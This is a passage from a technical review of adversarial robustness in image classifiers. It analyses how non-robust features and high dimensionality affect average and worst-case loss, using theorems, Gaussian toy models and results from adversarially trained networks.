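The networks also differ in how easily they reach the 90% threshold. Ordinary networks reach it routinely, but robust networks usually give correctly classified pictures a probability of only 60% to 70%. Adversarial training also changes slopes, boundaries and features at once, and any of these changes could lower both vulnerability and the participation ratio. A better test would be to train networks to have low-dimensional classes without showing them attacks, and then measure their robustness.

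### A theorem in the opposite direction

Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proved that a lower bound on robustness rises with dimension. Take a two-class ReLU network with N units and d inputs, and add a perturbation of length r in a random direction. The probability that the answer stays the same is at least

1 − N · exp(−a²d / (2r²)),

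where a is the distance from the input to the nearest wall, meaning either a unit's switching surface or the decision boundary. The proof works because a region has at most N walls, and in high dimensions a random step rarely points towards any of them.

With 3,072 inputs, 10,000 units, a = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the probability that the answer changes is at most 0.2%. With 300 inputs, the bound would guarantee nothing. In either case, an attacker needs a perturbation of only 0.05 if the nearest wall is the decision boundary. The theorem concerns random directions, so it is consistent with the earlier finding that noise is far less effective than a chosen perturbation of the same length.

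The bound is also very conservative, because every region crossing counts as a possible error. If 10,000 first-layer units had the weights of ±0.01 and the normally distributed pre-activations used earlier, the nearest switching surface would typically be about 0.0002 away. The bound would then be uninformative for any noise vector longer than a few thousandths.

The results conflict only if one ignores which perturbations they cover.

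| Result | Perturbation | What is random | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Best, ℓ2, on the sphere | The input | Some errors exist |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Best, mainly ℓ2 | The input | The class is spread out |
| Haldar and colleagues | Best off the manifold, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | The cluster offsets | Training has converged |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Gradient ascent, measured in ℓ2 | The starting noise | None; an experiment |
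| Kůrková | Random direction, fixed ℓ2 length | The perturbation | The input is far enough from every wall |

In high dimensions, a classifier can have an error close to nearly every input, even though nearly every direction from such an input leads to no error.

### Where geometry and features compete

Even the two spheres contain non-robust features. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still reach an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ by summing the squares of the rest. That sum is an extremely useful feature, but an attacker can reverse it with a perturbation of about 0.09, because only the coordinates it uses have to change. Reversing a classifier that uses the point's full length takes 0.15. The wrong coefficients in the network with squared units are a milder case. In this example, the geometric explanation, that rare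 errors lie nearby, and the explanation based on non-robust features describe the same directions.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot explain why robust networks compress the whole perceptual manifold instead of ignoring some features. But ignoring those features could cause the compression. If a network responds to thousands of faint patterns, a slight change to almost any noise can make it confident. Without those patterns, it needs coarser ones. There are fewer coarse patterns, so the samples that make the network confident vary in fewer ways.

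High dimension and non-robust features are competing explanations for the extra fragility in pictures with grey borders or copied pixels. Non-robust features cannot account for it, since the pictures contain no new patterns. But the extra fragility is not inevitable, because a classifier could ignore the border or average the copies.

Geometry does not explain the fixed-target relabelling experiment. Concentration of measure implies that a short path to another class exists, and off-manifold accounts imply that this path leads away from real pictures. Neither explains why a new network trained on the perturbed pictures, with labels that contradict the visible objects, would learn to recognise unaltered pictures of the target classes.

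## How does the share of non-robust directions change average and worst-case loss?

If ordinary classifiers rely on brittle patterns, an attack should do more damage when those patterns make up a larger share of what a classifier uses. We can calculate this effect exactly in simple models, but "share" can mean at least three things.

- The coordinate share is the fraction of input values that are non-robust.
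- The signal share is the fraction of the useful information about the label that those values carry.
- The weight share is the fraction of the classifier's total absolute weight that falls on them.

The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has one robust input value and 10,000 weak ones, so its coordinate share is about 99.99%. A classifier that uses only the robust value still has a weight share of zero, and an attacker gains almost nothing by changing the weak values.

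### Why high accuracy rules out robustness in one task

Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit on every classifier for this task, linear or not. The first value matches the label 95% of the time, and the weak values average η times the label. If a classifier has an error rate of δ without an attack, its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of at least 2η cannot exceed 19δ.

The proof compares two kinds of input. In an agreeing input, the first value matches the label. In a conflicting input, it has the wrong sign, so it contradicts the weak values. Let e₁ be the classifier's error rate on agreeing inputs and e₂ its error rate on conflicting ones. Its error rate without an attack is

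δ = 0.95·e₁ + 0.05·e₂.

The attacker shifts every weak value by 2η towards the wrong label and leaves the first value alone. An agreeing input then looks exactly like a conflicting input of the other class. The classifier assigns such inputs to the other class with probability 1 − e₂, so it gets the attacked input right with probability e₂. By the same argument, it gets an attacked conflicting input right with probability e₁. Its accuracy under attack is therefore

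0.95·e₂ + 0.05·e₁.

For a given δ, the accuracy under attack is highest when all the errors fall on conflicting inputs. Then e₂ = δ/0.05, and the accuracy under attack is 19δ.

| Accuracy without attack | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by following the weak values when they contradict the first value, and the attacker can create that contradiction at will.

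The number of weak values affects the limit only by changing how accurate a classifier can be. With η = 0.03 and 1,000 weak values, the most accurate classifier is right 95.8% of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 80%. With 10,000 weak values, the most accurate classifier is right 99.95% of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most 1%. The coordinate share is above 99.9% in both cases, but the weak values do more harm in the second because together they carry much more signal.

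Tsipras and colleagues also proved how the training loss affects a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training penalises inputs that fall too close to the boundary. They assumed d weak values, with η at least 4/√d. Ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under attack. Training on the worst-case loss gives the weak values zero weight, and the classifier is then right 95% of the time with or without an attack, as long as the budget is below 1. A weak value contributes η per unit of weight on average, but the attacker can subtract at least 2η, so any weight on it increases the worst-case loss.

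In Balcan and colleagues' game, too, a linear classifier gains nothing from an input value whose average product with the label is no larger than ε. Tsipras and colleagues checked this rule on handwritten fives and sevens. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised accuracy but lowered robustness. With few pixels, ordinary training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

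### Adding weak coordinates to a Gaussian task

A task with only Gaussian input values allows an exact calculation of both kinds of loss. Suppose each input value xᵢ equals μᵢ times the label plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. The best linear classifier without an attack uses the means as weights, so its score is the sum of all the μᵢxᵢ. If the label is +1, this score has a mean of ‖μ‖₂² and a standard deviation of ‖μ‖₂. The error rates, which are the average loss when each wrong answer costs 1, are

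- without an attack: Φ(−‖μ‖₂);
- with a random change of +ε or −ε in every value: about Φ(−‖μ‖₂ / √(1 + ε²));
- under the worst ℓ∞ attack: Φ(−(‖μ‖₂² − ε‖μ‖₁) / ‖μ‖₂).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The last formula subtracts the attacker's largest possible shift, ε‖μ‖₁, from the mean score.

This example uses ε = 0.1 and starts with 25 robust values, each with a mean of 0.4. It then adds N non-robust values, each with a mean of 0.04. The error rate without an attack depends on ‖μ‖₂², and the signal share in the table is the fraction of ‖μ‖₂² that comes from the non-robust values.

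| N | Coordinate share | Signal share | Weight share | Error, no attack | Error, random noise | Error, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 500 | 95% | 17% | 67% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 29% | 80% | 0.90% | 0.93% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 99% | 50% | 91% | 0.23% | 0.24% | 86% |

The added values cut the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs by a factor of ten, and random noise hardly changes that. But they raise its error rate under attack from 6.7% to 86%. A tester who measured only average-case loss would conclude that every added value helped.

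Each value adds μᵢ(μᵢ − ε) to the mean score after the attack. A robust value adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and a non-robust one adds 0.04 × (−0.06) = −0.0024. The 25 robust values add 3 in total, so 1,250 non-robust values cancel this and bring the worst-case error to 50%.

Cross-entropy shows the same reversal. For a typical input with N = 2,500, the classifier assigns the correct label a probability so close to 1 that the loss is about 0.0000001. The worst attack raises the loss to 6.0. With N = 0, the worst attack raises it only from 0.0003 to 0.0025.

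In the table, the total signal grows along with the non-robust share. Holding ‖μ‖₂² at 8 while replacing robust values with non-robust ones separates the two effects. The average-case loss then stays the same, with an error rate of 0.23% without an attack, but the worst-case loss depends heavily on the share. With 50 robust values and no others, the worst-case error is 1.7%. It rises to 6.9% when non-robust values supply 10% of the signal, 20% when they supply 20%, and 86% when they supply half.

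Worst-case error depends as much on the perturbation budget ε as on the share of non-robust directions. At ε = 0.03, the values with a mean of 0.04 count as robust, and the classifier with N = 2,500 has a worst-case error of only 4.8%.

### What it costs to drop the non-robust values

The defender can set the weights on the non-robust values to zero. For N = 2,500, this lowers the worst-case error from 86% to 6.7% and raises the ordinary error from 0.23% to 2.3%. No linear classifier has a lower worst-case error. The weight share falls to zero, but the coordinate share is still 99% because the data have not changed.

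The defender can also keep the non-robust values and reduce their weights.

| Weight on non-robust values, relative to the original | Error, no attack | Error, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.76% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.36% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.23% | 86% |

The last steps towards full weight reduce robustness the most and barely improve accuracy. Going from half to full weight lowers the ordinary error by 0.13 percentage points and raises the worst-case error by 36 percentage points.

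In this example, accuracy can drop under attack without a trade-off. With N = 0, the error rate rises from 2.3% to 6.7% under attack, but the same weights are best with and without the attack. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) similarly finds that, in the models it analyses, the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features and would disappear without them. The usefulness of those features also limits the size of the trade-off. In the Gaussian task, however, a small gain in ordinary accuracy can come with a large loss of robustness. The first 500 non-robust values improve accuracy by less than one percentage point but add 14 points to the worst-case error.

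### Narrow directions in the data

In the Gaussian task, every value has the same amount of noise. Ilyas and colleagues studied a version in which the data's spread differs between directions. Each class follows a Gaussian distribution. The two class means are negatives of each other, and both classes share the covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread in every direction. A model estimates the means and Σ from data and assigns each input to the class under which it is more likely.

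An ℓ2 constraint limits the length of an attacker's step equally in every direction. A step of a given length matters more to the model in a direction where the data vary little, because it covers more standard deviations there. Ilyas and colleagues equate the existence of non-robust features with this mismatch between ℓ2 distance and the model's measure of distance.

Their first theorem gives the size of the mismatch as a loss. The attacker has no fixed budget but pays a penalty for the perturbation's length, and a constant C sets the price. (The theorem states the penalty as C times the length, but the solution used in the proof is the one for the squared length.) In a direction where the data have variance σ, the best attack multiplies an input's distance from its class mean by Cσ/(Cσ − 1). The loss grows with the square of that distance, so each direction adds

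(Cσ / (Cσ − 1))² − 1

to the average loss. The formula requires C to be greater than 1/σ in every direction, because otherwise the attacker could profit from an unlimited perturbation.

If ten directions have a total variance of 10 and C is 2, the attack doubles distances in a direction with variance 1, which adds 3 to the loss. It multiplies distances by six in a direction with variance 0.6, which adds 35.

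| Variances of the ten directions | Added loss |
|---|---|
| All 1 | 30 |
| One 0.6, the others about 1.04 | about 59 |
| Five 0.6, five 1.4 | about 182 |

One narrow direction nearly doubles the added loss, and five make it six times as large. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when all the variances are equal. Their proof leaves out the usual factor of ½ in the Gaussian log-likelihood. Including it would halve all three figures without changing their ratios.

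This loss measures how improbable the attacked input is under its own class, not how often the classifier is wrong, and its formula doesn't include the class means. Suppose both classes have the same mean along a narrow direction that varies independently of the others. The classifier gives that direction no weight, so an attack along it cannot change any answer, but the direction still adds 35 to the loss. The theorem therefore shows how narrow directions make a probability model fragile, but those directions make its classifications fragile only if they also help separate the classes.

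The second theorem describes training against the attacker. For small enough budgets, the model still learns the true means, but in a direction with true variance σ it learns the variance

σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where λ falls as the budget grows. The proof limits the perturbation's average squared length, which becomes equivalent to limiting every perturbation as the number of dimensions grows.

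With λ = 100, for example, a direction with true variance 1 has a learned variance of 1.02, and a direction with true variance 0.01 has a learned variance of 0.026. The classifier's weight on a direction is the class mean divided by the learned variance. If both directions have the same class mean, ordinary training gives the narrow one 100 times the weight of the wide one. Robust training reduces that ratio to about 39, so the narrow direction keeps a smaller share of the weight. Ilyas and colleagues compare this to imposing a prior on the features, because the attacker's distance metric becomes part of what the model learns.

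### Blocks of robust and non-robust features

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) makes the coordinate share an explicit parameter. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and a fixed vector of true weights, sometimes with added noise, determines the label. A linear classifier learns from n examples in d dimensions. The theory gives exact error rates when n and d are very large and n/d is fixed.

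The input values fall into blocks, and each block has four main parameters:

- φ, its share of the coordinates;
- ψ, the variance of its values;
- Υ, its entry in the attack matrix, which is larger if the attacker can move the block's values further;
- Δ, its entry in the defence matrix, which is larger if training protects the block more strongly.

The paper's running text describes Υ and Δ the other way round, but these are the roles they have in its equations.

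Tanner and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts. The clean error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but that the attacker can move across the decision boundary. If the labels have no noise, the clean error is the angle between the learned and the true weights, divided by 180 degrees.

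The boundary error depends on how far the attacker can move the score, measured in standard deviations. If s is the classifier's average squared weight in a block, that reach is

ε · √(sum of φΥs / sum of φψs),

where both sums run over the blocks. Non-robust blocks have a small ψ compared with Υ, so they add more to the numerator than to the denominator.

Suppose the classifier has learned the true weights exactly, and all of them are equal. Each robust coordinate has variance 1 and each non-robust coordinate has variance 0.01, Υ is 1 for both blocks, and ε is 0.2. The clean error is zero whatever the blocks' sizes. The error under attack is 16% with no non-robust coordinates, 22% if they make up half of the total, and 46% if they make up 90%. In the last case, the non-robust coordinates supply only 8% of the score's variance.

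In this model, adversarial training helps only if the features differ in robustness. Tanner and colleagues proved that with a single block and plenty of data, it changes neither the clean error nor the error under attack, because there is no second, more robust block to shift weight to. With two blocks, which one is protected matters even with unlimited data. Protecting the non-robust block more strongly raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error, and their sum could rise or fall. For weak enough attacks, some shift of protection between the blocks always lowers the sum.

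Adversarial training can protect a classifier in some directions without reducing its accuracy. If the attack is strongest in directions perpendicular to the true weights, strong enough adversarial training removes the boundary error completely and leaves only the clean error, because those directions carry no information about the label. If the attack is strongest along the true weights, the classifier needs the same directions that the attacker exploits. The error under attack is then lowest at one training strength, which the defender has to find by trial.

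A defender who cannot tell the blocks apart can protect all directions equally. Tanner and colleagues found that this worked well, because the same perturbation disturbs non-robust features most and robust features have larger margins. Equal protection also worked on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, as did protecting each direction in inverse proportion to its variance.

### Attacks that leave the true label alone

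In the example with two blocks, the classifier had the true weights and no clean error, but it still failed on 16% to 46% of attacked inputs. Because the classifier and the true rule are identical, the true rule would have changed its answer on the same inputs. An adversarial example must keep its true label, so none of these failures should count as adversarial examples.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate such failures from genuine ones. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's answer and leaves the true score unchanged. For a linear rule, the perturbation must be perpendicular to the true weights. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, a consistent attack on an input x exists only if

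ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|,

where w is the classifier's list of weights and w⊥ is the part of it perpendicular to the true weights. For an unrestricted attack, the full length ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w⊥‖₂.

The difference can be large. Suppose the data spread equally in all directions, the labels have no noise, and an unrestricted attacker can move the score by half a standard deviation. Compare a classifier that has the true weights with one whose weights are about 18 degrees off (a cosine of 0.95).

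| | True weights | Weights 18 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 0% | 10.1% |
| Error under any attack | 38.3% | 38.9% |
| Error under consistent attacks | 0% | 17.5% |

The usual measure of robustness hardly distinguishes the perfect classifier from the flawed one. Under consistent attacks, the gap is 17.5 percentage points.

Because of the condition on w⊥, a consistent attack in this model uses only weight that is unrelated to the true rule. The classifier has that weight because it learned from too few examples. The weight shrinks as the number of examples grows, but it never vanishes for the kinds of true weights considered. Consistent attacks therefore resemble adversarial bugs more than the reversal of a useful pattern, which is awkward for the theory of non-robust features.

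The task of Tsipras and colleagues leads to the opposite view because it defines the true label differently. In that task, the label is chosen first and the input is generated from it, so changing the weak values does not change the label. In the linear model of Vilucchio and colleagues, the label is a function of the input, so changing a useful value changes the evidence on which the label depends. People decide the labels of photographs and ignore faint patterns, which is closer to the definition of Tsipras and colleagues. Whether a non-robust feature is a weakness or legitimate evidence depends on which definition one chooses, and neither calculation can determine that choice.

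Requiring an unchanged true score is also stricter than requiring an unchanged label, since a perturbation can lower the score of a clear example without changing its class. The consistent error rates are therefore lower bounds on the error rates that label-preserving attacks can cause.

Vilucchio and colleagues also asked whether extra parameters make a classifier more vulnerable. In a second model, a small number of hidden variables determine the label, and the classifier sees p noisy features derived from them. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables. With well-tuned robust training, increasing p relative to the number of examples lowered the total error under consistent attacks, but the share of inputs misclassified only because of the attack stayed about the same or rose slightly. Both trends reversed when p became extremely large. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same kind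 of data showed the same trends over the moderate range of p. Studies may therefore disagree about whether large networks are more fragile because they use different measures or cover different ranges.

### Accuracy and robustness in trained networks

Real networks show a trade-off like the one in these models, but it is less strict. Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of different sizes and tested each network against attacks of the same size it was trained on. The results date from 2018, and later networks do much better against attacks of size 8/255.

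| Budget | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

A larger budget makes more features non-robust. A robust network then has to give up more features, so its accuracy without an attack falls, as expected. Part of that fall comes from limits on data, network size or training method, as the leaderboard showed.

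Adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, depending on the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets, adversarial training raised accuracy, especially on MNIST. The perturbed pictures probably acted as extra training examples and kept the networks from fitting accidental patterns. With larger training sets this benefit shrank, and adversarial training eventually lowered accuracy.

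*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ordinary ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations fooled the more accurate ones. In one of its fitted curves, the ℓ∞ distance needed to fool a model falls from about 0.046 at 60% accuracy to 0.016 at 80%. This would be expected if the more accurate models gained their accuracy by using more non-robust features. However, the models also differ in architecture and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

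A task can have non-robust features without a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution for which some classifiers are both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with standard loss functions still produces an accurate but fragile classifier there, and only robust training produces one that is both accurate and robust. The weight on non-robust directions then results from the training method, and the defender can correct it without losing accuracy, unlike in the task with one strong value and many weak ones.

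### Has anyone measured the share in a trained network?

The linear models leave out much of what happens in a deep network. They have one fixed list of weights, but the slope of a deep network changes from input to input as units switch on and off, so a direction that is non-robust for one picture may be harmless for the next. Deep networks also learn their features instead of receiving them as coordinates, and those features can overlap. The calculations also assume that the experimenter knows which values are robust, which nobody knows for photographs.

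Elimadi's toy network is nonlinear and has a known list of features, but the experiment kept the split at 30 strong and 70 weak features, so it did not test how the loss changes with the share of non-robust features. Elimadi argues informally that each non-robust feature an attacker flips adds its own squared error, so the loss rises with the number of flipped features.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, come closest to measuring this effect directly. An extremely wide network trained in very small steps behaves like a simpler model whose predictions depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. Its output can be split exactly into a sum of features, one for each eigenvector of the matrix of similarities between training images. The eigenvalues determine the order in which the network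 learns these features.

They tested the first 100 features of several kernels on tasks that included telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They measured a feature's usefulness by its accuracy when used alone as a classifier, and its robustness by that accuracy under a one-step attack. Many of the 100 features were useful but had little or no accuracy under attack, and these looked random to a person. The robust features were mostly those with the largest eigenvalues, so a network learns them early and adds the non-robust ones later.

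The kernel approximates some networks reasonably well. For wide two-layer networks trained slowly, the kernel's gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the network's, and attacks computed from the kernel alone eventually brought the network's accuracy to 0%. But the result is a scatter plot of usefulness against robustness for 100 features. The fraction of points in the non-robust corner would be a coordinate share, and as the Gaussian example shows, we can infer little about the worst-case loss from that share without the features' weights.

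Tsilivis and Kempe also tried the remedy that worked in the Gaussian example, keeping only the robust features, but could not get a classifier that was both robust and reasonably accurate. Individually robust features can evidently add up to a non-robust score, as in feature averaging.

For ordinary convolutional networks, Tsilivis and Kempe tracked a measure closer to a weight share. At intervals during training, they computed the network's current kernel and the share of the sum of its squared eigenvalues that came from the 20 largest. Adversarial training gave these top directions a substantially larger share than ordinary training did. If the top directions are also the robust ones in these networks, adversarial training shifts weight towards robust features, as the linear models predict. However, they had shown that the top directions are the robust ones only for fixed kernels, and adversarial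 training also changed which features the top directions represent.

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, work with the next-to-last layer of an already trained network. They find the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary and give each direction a score for each class,

(variance along the direction) × (the class's weight on the direction)².

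Removing all but the highest-scoring directions for each class from the final layer's weights made networks, including some of the strongest adversarially trained ones, more robust on several datasets. This adds no computation when the network runs.

One could turn these scores into a share by dividing the sum for the discarded directions by the total. This would be a share of the signal, since each score measures how much a direction contributes to the class score on ordinary inputs. The scores don't measure how far an attacker can push the activations along each direction. Singh and colleagues derive the ranking from a bound that assumes the attacker's effect has the same limit in every direction. If activations are much easier to push along some directions than others, a high-scoring direction could still be brittle.
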